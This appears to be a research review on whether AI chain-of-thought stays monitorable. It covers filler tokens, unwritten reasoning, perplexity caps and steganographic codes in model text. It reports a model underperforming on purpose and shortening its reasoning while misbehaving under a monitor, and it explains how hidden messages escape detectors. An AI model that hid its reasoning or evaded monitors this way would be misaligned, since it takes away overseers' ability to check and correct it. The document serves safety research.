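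Some evidence suggests that filler can improve answers without giving the model room to reason. Baherwani and colleagues prevented filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. On multiplication without worked examples, the model scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with the blocked filler. The model couldn't have used the blocked filler to work on the question, so nearly all of the gain must have another cause. Qwen3.5's collapse after a list of animals also shows that filler can change how a model answers.

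When Brauer and colleagues swapped the dots between two problems, the model moved towards the other problem's answer, and the effect came from the positions where the relevant number was readable. The sceptic's explanation doesn't fit this result, because a general nudge would be much the same for every problem and swapping the dots should make little difference. The most likely conclusion is that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 do real work at the filler positions, while some of Qwen3-235B's small gains come from a change in attention or position.

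Opus 4.5 is harder to judge. Filler raised its multiplication score by 8.9 points when placed after the question but only 1.6 when placed before it. Mentioning the filler in the prompt made no difference. These results are what we would expect if the model uses the filler to reason. But filler after the question also puts more distance between the question and the answer, and nobody has run a transplant on Opus 4.5 to rule out an effect of that distance. The same doubt applies to the test with the hidden condition.

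### What a developer could limit

Removing obvious filler is easy. Software can block a long row of dots, and an agent that printed a hundred of them before a repair would attract attention anyway. If the system deletes the dots from the transcript afterwards, it also has to process the remaining text again before the model continues, because what the model computed from the dots stays in the KV cache.

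Filler that looks useful is much harder to remove. Pfau and colleagues point out that almost any text can serve as filler if it takes little computation to produce, including the question repeated back to the user. The billing agent could use a summary of its instructions, a copyright notice or a page of routine test code. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test natural reasoning as filler, so their results don't show how much room such text provides. Text that the agent only reads could also serve as filler. If the agent opens a long file after learning its task, it can work on something else at every token in that file.

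A cap on padding would have to be very tight to remove the benefit. Kimi K2.5 gained 17 points from counting to 25, which is about as long as a sentence or two. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, the gains levelled off and eventually shrank as the filler grew longer, so a cap of several hundred tokens would leave most of the benefit. But capping everything the agent writes at 25 tokens would stop it from doing its job, and even milder limits can cut into useful reasoning.

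Developers often compress models through quantization, which stores the weights as coarser numbers, but this doesn't seem to reduce the spare capacity. Brauer and colleagues used versions with 4-bit weights to get their results on sums of atomic numbers, and filler still improved performance. The hidden values were also about as easy to read as in an 8-bit version of DeepSeek V3. In correct answers, both numbers were among the ten strongest candidates 63.1% of the time at 4 bits and 63.6% at 8 bits.

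But this compression did not cover the parts that matter most for filler. The Kimi K2 version kept all its attention weights at 16 bits, and the DeepSeek V3 version did the same for a component that produces keys and values. Neither version compressed the internal states. Reducing the precision of those states might have more effect, since filler has less power in London and Kanade's theorems when the network's numbers have a fixed precision. None of these studies tried this, and it would probably also make the model worse at its assigned work.

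The remaining option is for developers to read their own models' internal states. This looks more promising than banning filler because it also applies to hidden work behind ordinary text. So far, it has worked only on problems where the hidden value is a number or a name and the model has no reason to conceal it. The logit lens reveals only what corresponds to words in the model's vocabulary. Brauer and colleagues think a capable judge might infer a goal or an intention to deceive from related words, but they haven't tested this. Such tools may also fail on models trained to conceal something. Donnelly and colleagues' model was trained to keep quiet about being tested, and three families of similar tools couldn't reliably detect its judgement about whether it was being tested. A model trained to avoid detection by such tools might also spread its work across its internal states in ways that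 look harmless.

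## How fast is unwritten reasoning improving, and what drives it?

Greenblatt's two-hop tests showed clear progress between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Scores like these depend on how hard the questions are, and a test stops being informative once models get everything right. Researchers therefore also measure no-CoT capability by how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

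### From unwritten answers to human minutes

To find this time horizon, researchers time skilled people on a range of problems and tell the model to answer each one immediately. They then fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took, and read off the time at which the model succeeds on half the problems. For example, if a model solves 80% of the problems that take a person two minutes, 50% of those that take eight and 20% of those that take half an hour, its no-CoT time horizon is eight minutes.

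The conversion to human time works best for comparing models on the same tasks. An eight-minute horizon in maths doesn't mean that the model does eight minutes of human thinking in its forward passes. People multiply four-digit numbers slowly and on paper, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 usually gets such products right without writing anything down. A model with that horizon could still be bad at guessing whether a reviewer will notice a weak check, even though a person might do this in ten seconds.

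The measurement fails if the model reasons in writing anyway. OpenAI doesn't let the public run GPT-6 Astra with reasoning turned off, and other models sometimes write out steps after being told not to. Discarding those answers can inflate the score, as it probably did for Opus 4.6 in the filler tests. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used a stricter rule for Claude models. According to *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), a satirical AI-written digest of the analysis, it excluded any model that reasoned in writing in more than 10% of its answers, and for the remaining models it counted every such answer as wrong. The rule can therefore lower a model's score by at most ten percentage points.

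Guessing can also raise a score, especially when a question has only a few possible answers. Some guesses use the structure of the problem. For example, whole-number division drops the remainder, so dividing any number from 0 to 6 by 7 gives 0. When a long calculation ends with such a division, a model can sometimes predict the result without following the earlier steps.

### Why better prediction brings more unwritten reasoning

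In the November 2026 study that predicted a decline in monitorability, OpenAI looked for causes at several stages of model development. It used two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability (how well a model can shape its written reasoning when instructed to).

Models reasoned better without a chain of thought (CoT) if their base model, the version that comes out of pre-training, had lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could both increase CoT controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes in its CoT. For the billing agent, this means that better pre-training would let it do more inside its forward passes, while more reinforcement learning might make it better at choosing what its notes reveal. OpenAI calls the measures of no-CoT capability and CoT controllability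 imperfect, and neither shows whether a model has anything to hide.

The result for reinforcement learning partly reverses an earlier one. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that larger models had more control over their CoT, but that control fell with more training after pre-training and when models had to reason for longer. With Astra, control rose during training. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, the safety report it published with the model, that it was trying to understand the rise and whether it could be reversed in future models. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on how a developer does it.

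Lower perplexity is partly a direct measurement of better unwritten reasoning, because a base model predicts each token in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps first. If a text contains "37 × 24 =", only a model that can multiply within that pass, or has memorised the product, will give 888 a high probability. Perplexity averages over a vast number of predictions, many of which depend more on grammar, facts or style than on reasoning.

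*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave log-perplexities for OpenAI's own models. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct token. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

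Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. If no-CoT capability follows perplexity, it has probably been improving faster too.

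The sudden change of pace may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects such an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. But that correction would mainly affect comparisons with the oldest models, and the steep fall began much later, with GPT-5.3.

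### An estimate of 25 minutes

In December 2026, draganover compared base models' perplexity with how well the finished models reason without a written chain of thought (their no-CoT capability). Lower perplexity consistently went with higher no-CoT capability. The relationship was roughly linear, which the analysis took to imply that no-CoT capability is growing exponentially. According to Barlark, the analysis estimated that OpenAI's latest internal model could, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with an error range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend holds, models will manage hour-long tasks by 2027.

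The range is wide, and the estimate for 2027 assumes that perplexity keeps falling. Still, the basic relationship doesn't depend on OpenAI's measurements alone. The analysis also estimated the perplexity of 25 open-weight models on code, documents and Slack messages from one alignment team. The models are unlikely to have been trained on this private material, so they probably couldn't score well by remembering it.

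A correlation across models doesn't show that perplexity is the cause, because newer models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's study and the way base models make predictions suggest that at least part of the effect is real. But how well perplexity predicts no-CoT capability also depends on how similar the models' designs are, and GPT-6 Astra may be an exception.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In the system card, OpenAI compared monitors that read only the CoT, only the actions, or both, and found that monitorability had fallen. Astra's CoT contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' CoTs did. The decline was concentrated in a few tests, including those on destructive actions, SHADE-Arena's secret side tasks and health questions, while results on several others stayed close to perfect. Astra also wrote less reasoning overall, so monitors had less to read.

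Some of the results are more worrying than a general drop. When Astra knew that a monitor was reading its CoT, it sometimes shortened the CoT disproportionately while misbehaving. It could also do deliberately poor work without detection when told to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing so covertly. The models' control over their CoT also rose sharply. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

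However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could evade monitors on tasks it couldn't do without a CoT. When Astra had to solve a secret maths problem while working on something else, a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected it. Emmons and colleagues also found that models revealed what they were doing when they needed written steps. These results are less reassuring for Astra than for older models, because Astra can do more without written steps.

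In results included in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon in maths at around 30 minutes, far above that of any earlier GPT model. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. The institute also had little time for the analysis and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent. Its estimate is higher than draganover's central estimate for an even newer OpenAI model. The two figures may come from different tasks, but the gap is another reason to treat the institute's estimate with caution.

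OpenAI staff attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the CoT. Outside researchers were less sure, partly because The Information had reported shortly before the release that Astra was a looped transformer. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Sebastian Raschka thinks this is very likely but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. He also expects that better training methods and data explain most of Astra's performance.

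Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This doesn't settle whether Astra loops its layers because, as Raschka points out, it would be true both of a model with twice as many ordinary layers and of one that runs its layers twice. The small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for instance, runs 22 layers twice, which gives it the same depth as a 44-layer model. Pachocki's statement also leaves open whether any loops in Astra share cache slots. OpenAI might have had a good reason to avoid such sharing, since Nanbeige's developers tried it and got a worse model, but Huginn showed no such loss.

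LatentMathBench, an independent test, measures unwritten serial reasoning more directly. It gives the model a list of small calculations on variables such as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each line changes one variable, often using results from earlier lines, and the model must immediately state the final value of one variable. The test's instructions suppress written reasoning, and Astra's reported count of reasoning tokens was zero every time. The horizon here is the number of lines at which a model succeeds half the time.

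On the original version, Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. But Astra could predict the result of some long, simple problems without doing all the steps, so the creator later added two versions that make this harder. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, an operation on binary digits. Unlike whole-number division, these operations don't turn different starting values into the same result. All the models scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

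The number of lines overstates how many steps a model has to do in sequence. In a sample problem with 20 lines, only 11 affect the answer, because later lines overwrite the results of the rest. The longest chain of lines that each depend on the one before is eight lines long. Each line also ends with an unfinished comment, such as "b is now ...", which gives the model a few extra tokens to compute on, much like filler. These details make the scores hard to convert into a number of serial steps, but they don't explain why Astra did so much better than other models on the same problems.

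Doubling the depth alone wouldn't explain a sevenfold increase in horizon over GPT-4 if the number of solvable steps grew in proportion to depth. Astra may use its layers much more efficiently, or its design may contain a longer path than Pachocki's statement suggests. LatentMathBench can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether Astra is unusual among frontier models, because it covered only OpenAI's models. The interface for two recent Claude models blocked the requests.

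Perplexity doesn't fully explain GPT-6.2 Astra's performance either. When draganover fitted the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT capability to models released before Astra, Astra scored 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark and about eight above it on another. Barlark explains that Astra had seemed to follow the trend in OpenAI's own analysis because OpenAI had included it when fitting the line. An extreme point pulls the line towards itself, so draganover's method is the better test of whether Astra is unusual. The exact number of standard deviations isn't very informative, though, because it depends on how closely the earlier models happened to follow the line.

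Together, the measurements make it likely that Astra gained more unwritten reasoning than its improvement in perplexity would predict. They are weaker evidence that looping is the reason. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how the cache works and testing otherwise similar models with and without loops.

### The wider trend

Astra is the best-documented case, but the UK AI Security Institute has found similar changes in its tests of frontier models. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight*, which described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. Since then, its pre-release tests have tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. Taylor and colleagues reported in December that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

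The last finding matters most because the institute was already expecting a decline. Its wording is consistent with some properties not having weakened, so it doesn't show that every model is getting harder to monitor in every way.

Before Astra, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) raised a similar worry, that changes in training methods, data or scale might damage monitorability. Soon after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was progressively diminishing. This is a serious admission, because OpenAI uses CoT monitoring as a major source of evidence that its models behave well.

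Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has also warned against a race that would make models unmonitorable. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Constantin notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for such a report to the EU's AI Office.

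### Would a cap on perplexity cap unwritten reasoning?

If lower perplexity drives no-CoT capability, limiting how low it goes might keep more of a model's reasoning in writing. OpenAI has proposed such limits for a broader purpose. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. A week later, as The Next Web reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, with perplexity as the suggested measure.

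Perplexity is an attractive measure because developers already track it and because it reflects improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss. But companies divide text into tokens differently, and the score also depends on the text they test. Mowshowitz therefore considers it more useful at first for comparing successive models from one company than for comparing models from different companies.

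Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning if they used it as the limit.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. He fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a general capability score from log-perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress, with a 95% confidence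 interval of 35% to 75%.

If this also applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other improvements. His result held when he measured perplexity on web text or other material instead of code, which weakens part of Ord's objection to OpenAI's graph.

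A perplexity cap might slow unwritten reasoning by more than half. Ivanov's scores come from models that can write out their reasoning, so some of the progress at fixed perplexity may reflect better use of the CoT, which a monitor can read. No-CoT capability seems to depend more on pre-training, the stage that the cap restricts. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with written reasoning turned off.

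Manipulation is a problem for any version of the cap. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token that contains a Z, so its perplexity on the test text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. A company could look for subtler ways to make its model predict the test text badly without making it less useful.

The architectural objection is more specific to hidden reasoning. A developer could add loops, or let them share cache space, and gain more unwritten reasoning than one would predict from the perplexity score. Astra's position above draganover's line may be an example. If the loops also lower perplexity, the cap would restrict only part of the gain. According to Barlark, draganover concluded that pausing improvements in perplexity is probably necessary to pause the growth of no-CoT capability, but wouldn't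 be enough.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning creates another difficulty, because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. A perplexity cap could therefore leave the billing agent less able to plan inside its forward passes, while encouraging its developer to use training that makes it better at keeping a plan out of its notes. The difference between OpenAI's March and November results suggests that whether this happens depends on the kind of reinforcement learning.

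A limit on perplexity would work better alongside a limit on opaque serial depth and direct tests of what the model can do without a CoT. The tests would catch gains that the two limits missed, unless the model deliberately performed badly. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. That would let outsiders check whether a new design gives a model more room for hidden reasoning than its perplexity suggests.

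## How much can ordinary text hide, and can models reason through it?

Limits on depth or perplexity restrict what a model can work out inside the network, but they don't restrict reasoning that passes through the written text in a form that readers don't recognise. Such reasoning is dangerous only if the text has room for a hidden message and the model can use that message to reason. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much text can hide, and it is much more than current models are known to have used for reasoning.

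### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of the problem in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange and will send them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Encryption alone doesn't help, because a page of scrambled characters would give them away. They need to hide their plan in letters that look ordinary to the warden.

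A letter has room for a hidden message only where its writer could have written something else. Entropy measures that freedom. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A choice between two words can hide one bit only if both are equally likely. If the writer would normally use one word 90% of the time and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. To avoid suspicion, the writer has to keep using each word about as often as before, so the hidden message can only replace the randomness in that choice. That is why *Shifting-Merging* (2025), which describes a method for hiding messages in model-written text, treats entropy as the upper limit on capacity.

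Suppose the billing agent writes 500 tokens of debugging notes, with half a bit of free choice in each. The notes can hide at most 250 bits, or about 31 characters, but changing a few words could garble a code that dense. If the agent instead hides one bit in each of 25 sentences, using choices that survive small edits, it can hide 25 bits, or about three characters. That is still enough to pick out one of 33 million messages that both sides already know, such as "use the third plan".

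*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy of answers from a small Llama 2 model. Answers to general requests averaged 783 bits over about 1,270 characters, and answers to maths questions averaged 521 bits over about 810 characters. At roughly four characters per token, both come to about 2.5 bits per token, which is five times the figure in the billing example.

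There are two reasons to use a lower figure. First, much of the measured entropy lies in choices that affect the content, such as which example to give or which method to try, and a model can't make those freely without sometimes writing a worse answer. Second, newer models are more predictable. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) notes that this reduces the room for hidden bits, even though the models' text is more varied and fluent. In an extreme case, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a 99.89% probability as the first word of its reasoning, which leaves room for about a hundredth of a bit in that token.

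*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes a dedicated program whose average capacity for hidden information approaches the ceiling, which is the entropy of the text. Such a program can read the exact probability of every possible token and choose the token itself. A language model has less control, because separate software normally draws each token at random from the probabilities that the network produces. To plant a particular word, the network has to make that word almost certain. An overseer who can see the probabilities might notice that one word is almost certain where several would usually be likely.

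A scheme's capacity depends on how much of the message reaches the receiver. Roger and Greenblatt measure this as mutual information, the amount by which the decoded message reduces uncertainty about the original. If a receiver recovers a 30-bit message perfectly half the time and gets nonsense otherwise, their formula gives a capacity of 14 bits. Some of the schemes they built with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality, though entropy would have allowed hundreds.

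### How suspicious does the text look?

A hidden message also has to escape notice. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test between two explanations of a letter. Let *P*_C be the distribution of innocent letters and *P*_S the distribution of letters that carry messages. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between them:

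*D* = Σ *P*_C(*x*) log₂ [*P*_C(*x*) / *P*_S(*x*)].

If the two distributions are identical, *D* is zero and reading the letter doesn't help the warden. Otherwise, *D* limits how well the warden can detect hidden messages. For example, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−*D*), which is 99.3% when *D* = 0.01.

But over 1,000 independent letters with the same small difference, the total difference is 10, and the warden's minimum chance of missing the code falls to about one in a thousand. An agent that uses a code in thousands of notes therefore runs a much greater risk of detection than one that uses it once.

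Cachin warned that the result is only as good as the description of innocent text. A random string of bits is undetectable among other random strings, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. With language models, describing innocent text is the main obstacle. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting a sample of innocent reasoning would require already knowing which chains of thought contain a code. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so a sample from one may not work for another. OpenAI's o3, for example, has produced strangely worded reasoning, and nobody knows whether the odd words carry hidden information.

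### Carrying bits and computing with them

A message to another model is the closest match to the prisoners' letters. The billing agent could decide what to say, then encode it in a note that a second agent will read before deploying the repair. The second agent can take as long as it needs to decode the note. Agreeing on a code is harder, since the two agents may have different instructions and no private channel for arranging one. This would be easier for copies of the same model if training had given them all the same code.

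Encoded reasoning is a message from the model to its own later steps. Agreeing on a code is less of a problem here because the same weights write and read the text, and Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can teach both halves of a code at once. But a model can do much less computation before each coded word than a program can. In one or a few forward passes, it has to decode what it hid earlier, take the next step of its hidden reasoning, find a word that records the result and keep the visible sentence sensible. Each of these depends on the one before, so they compete for the same layers. Roger and Greenblatt mention that their programmed schemes could run long calculations and rely on secrets arranged in advance, and that a model may be unable to do either.

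Roger and Greenblatt estimate that if a model could reason through information hidden in its text, the number of unseen serial steps could rise from the number of layers to the number of layers times the number of tokens. For a 60-layer model that writes 500 tokens, that would be 30,000 steps instead of 60, although encoding and decoding the hidden information would use up many of them. The model's opaque serial depth would not include these extra steps.

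A narrow hidden channel limits how much information a model can hold at once more than how many reasoning steps it can take. To follow a coin through a thousand flips, a model only has to store which side is up, which takes one bit. Planning usually requires more. The billing agent would have to keep track of a file, a reviewer, a weakness and an excuse, and a narrow channel would force it to drop some of them or spread them over many sentences.

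A CoT can also mislead a monitor without containing a code. Training may shift a word's meaning away from the one an outside reader would assume, or the text may convey something through its tone. The reasoning is still in the visible text, so a monitor that knows the new meaning can follow all of it.

### What models have managed

Roger and Greenblatt gave an early demonstration of encoded reasoning in 2023. They wanted GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. The prompt gave only the user's birth year and whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year, then who won, then what liking or disliking the winner implied about the user's politics.

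Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in which each of the 18 possible election years had its own bland opening sentence. For example, the model could write the opening for 1972 and use it as a reminder of the year. It agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version trained to answer at once. A third version, which began with a random one of these sentences, did no better than the version that answered at once, so the gain came from the information in the opening and not from the extra tokens.

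The model used the code to hide only one intermediate result, one of 18 possible years, which takes just over four bits. Although the researchers supplied the code, the model failed to learn it properly in two of six training runs.

By 2025, frontier models could do a little hidden reasoning in ordinary text from instructions alone. Zolkowski and colleagues asked models to answer an innocent question while secretly working on a different one. In one example, a model had to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien life. It also had to track an imaginary agent through twelve moves and say whether the agent ended up facing north or south. The model was supposed to record the agent's direction using a pattern in the explanation.

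The model's correct answer in that example proves little, because a guess would be right half the time and the puzzle is easy enough to solve without notes. GPT-4.5 did hardly better with this kind of code than with no reasoning at all. Anwar and colleagues conclude more broadly that models can reason with simple codes when asked, but do so less well as the text becomes more complex.

NEST, a 2026 study of 28 models, is more negative. Its revised version finds no evidence that current frontier models can reason steganographically when prompted to. This doesn't rule out that fine-tuning could teach a model to do so, and the 2023 experiment shows that fine-tuning can at least teach a simple code.

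### Codes that models invent under a penalty

A model can find a code on its own if training rewards it for doing so. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised them for reasoning with certain words they would normally need. No prompt suggested a code.

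In one task, Qwen2.5-3B had to multiply two numbers and was penalised for using the multiplication sign. It switched to a word for multiplication. When the researchers penalised that word and a few alternatives, it switched to a different symbol. When they extended the list to about 70 terms, it used a rare character that looks almost the same as the original sign. Its method of multiplying stayed the same throughout.

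In another task, the same model had to follow a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". It learned to use two arbitrary letters instead, and the pair differed between training runs. To check that the model relied on the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the first one themselves and let the model continue. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, as one would expect if the model relied on the letter, since a fixed letter is right for only about half the problems. When they began the line but left out the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%.

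The last task shows that a code can spread beyond what training penalised. A 7B model answered questions about what characters in a story know and believe, with a penalty for using certain characters' names. It began to use substitutes such as nicknames, and it did the same for names in test stories that it had never seen in training, so it had learned to replace names in general. A developer who penalises one harmless kind of phrase might therefore get substitutes for related phrases too.

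The conditions favoured codes, however. In the multiplication and coin tasks, the researchers penalised very short answers so that the model couldn't avoid the penalty for forbidden words by writing nothing. They also added the forbidden words in stages and encouraged the model to keep varying its wording. Even so, only one of three final runs on the coin task succeeded. The monitor was also about as weak as possible, since it only searched for forbidden strings.

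### Are these cases steganography?

Artem Karpov, who works on hidden messages in model text, objects that several well-known examples aren't steganography. In Karpov's view, steganographic text must look innocent and require a special way of reading. Two unexplained letters in a sequence of coin flips meet only the second condition. Anyone can see that they stand for something, and an overseer could interrupt the model and ask what. Karpov calls this ciphered reasoning.

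Karpov makes a similar complaint about an experiment in which a model learned to describe loan applicants of one nationality more negatively. The negative tone may influence the decision, but any reader can notice it. Karpov also doesn't count invented excuses for cheating on a test as steganography, because the text gives false reasons but contains no hidden message. By this standard, there is still no convincing demonstration of a dangerous steganographic CoT.

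Skaf and colleagues use a looser definition. They call a CoT steganographic *to a given monitor* if that monitor can't detect the reasoning and the model needs the specific tokens to solve the task. This definition is useful because a code that fools the monitor in use is a problem even if a better monitor would detect it. But it also means that almost any substitution counts as steganography when the monitor only searches for a list of words. Karpov's definition is better for judging how much to worry about hidden reasoning getting past a capable monitor, and the coin experiment gives little reason to worry about that.

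The distinction also affects which remedies work. Using a stronger monitor or asking the model about the text may be enough to deal with a cipher or words used with shifted meanings. Neither would necessarily work against text that gives no hint of hidden content.

### Testing who can use the text

Anwar and colleagues measure how much the text helps a model answer a question, rather than judging how the text looks. They give the same reasoning to two models. The receiver is the model under suspicion, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any hidden code. Both must answer a test question immediately, once with the reasoning and once without. If the reasoning helps the receiver much more than the sentinel, it probably contains something that only the receiver can read.

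Suppose both models solve 40% of the problems without the reasoning. With it, the receiver solves 90% and the sentinel 50%. The reasoning is worth 50 points to the receiver and 10 to the sentinel, so the steganographic gap is 40 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.8, which means that 80% of the useful information was out of the sentinel's reach. In general, the normalised gap is

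1 − (sentinel's gain) / (receiver's gain).

The measure gave sensible results when the researchers knew the right answer. They applied a simple cipher to a growing share of the words in a CoT and showed the sentinel only the ciphered version, and the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They also trained models to use code words for the two sides of a coin, much as Skaf and colleagues had done. When the receiver used the larger of two codebooks, the gap was 0.92 if the sentinel knew no code words and 0.29 if it knew half of them. The gap was close to zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model.

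They also ran a version of the loan experiment, using data in which applications from English people always failed and those from Welsh people always succeeded. They trained a model to summarise each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decide from the summary alone. It learned to convey the bias through the summary's tone and made the expected decision about 90% of the time. An untrained sentinel did just as well with the same summaries, so there was no positive gap. This supports Karpov's view of the case, since any capable reader could extract the information.

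When made to reason for longer about the coin traces, the sentinel worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank, so a short code for a simple task hides reasoning poorly. The choice of sentinel also matters. A weaker model sometimes gained more from lightly ciphered reasoning than the receiver did, because it had needed more help to begin with, and this could mask a real code.

The main limitation is that overseers have to guess the secret well enough to choose a test question about it. In one experiment, the cipher scrambled words but left numbers alone, so the sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve maths problems, and the gap on that test was near zero. The same text also contained remarks about being tested, and the gap was large on a question about those. Similarly, if the billing agent's notes record which reviewer is careless, a test of how well the notes help to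 fix the bug would not detect it.

The test also assumes that a hidden message has an effect soon enough to measure, so it would miss an instruction that the agent intends to use next month. It further assumes that the suspect model will use its own secret code when someone else presents the text. A schemer that recognised the test could ignore the hidden message, and the gap would disappear.

### Can models control what they write?

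To hide a message on purpose, a model has to control the wording of its reasoning while it solves the task. In March 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues released CoT-Control, a benchmark they built with OpenAI to test much simpler kinds of control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem with an instruction about how to write the CoT, such as avoiding a relevant word, using only lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence.

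Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its chains of thought, so it clearly understood them but followed them much less often while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the 13 frontier models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

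Control rose with model size and fell with longer reasoning, though the benefit of size tapered off in the larger open-weight models. Control also tended to be lower on harder problems. During reinforcement learning on maths, a 7B model's score fell more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most about four percentage points. These results are encouraging for monitoring, because a scheming model would most need control during long reasoning on hard problems.

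Van Deventer and colleagues noticed that most failures on their tasks began with the first token. For example, a model that nearly always opens with "Okay" breaks an instruction to write in capitals with its first word. The researchers banned the usual opening words and let the model continue freely. In another version, they also showed it an example of reasoning that followed the instruction. The table gives the average compliance score across eight kinds of instruction.

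| Model | Instruction only | Usual opening banned | Opening banned, with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8% | 25.4% | 49.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2.9% | 22.5% | 37.4% |

These models evidently had more control than they showed under plain instructions. A model doesn't need an unusual opening to slip something misleading into the middle of its reasoning, so the low scores may understate what it could do.

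The interventions mostly helped with adding text or changing its style. Leaving things out seems to be a separate skill. Across twelve models, those that were better at avoiding a word tended to be slightly worse at the other kinds of control. They also tended to be harder to monitor (a correlation of −0.55) on a physics test in which the monitor had to identify the theorems a model used. Models that were good at adding text or changing style tended to be easier to monitor on that test. Results on other tests were mixed, and twelve models are too few to settle the question. But a single overall score could hide a rise in the skill that matters most for concealment, so Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting each kind of control separately.

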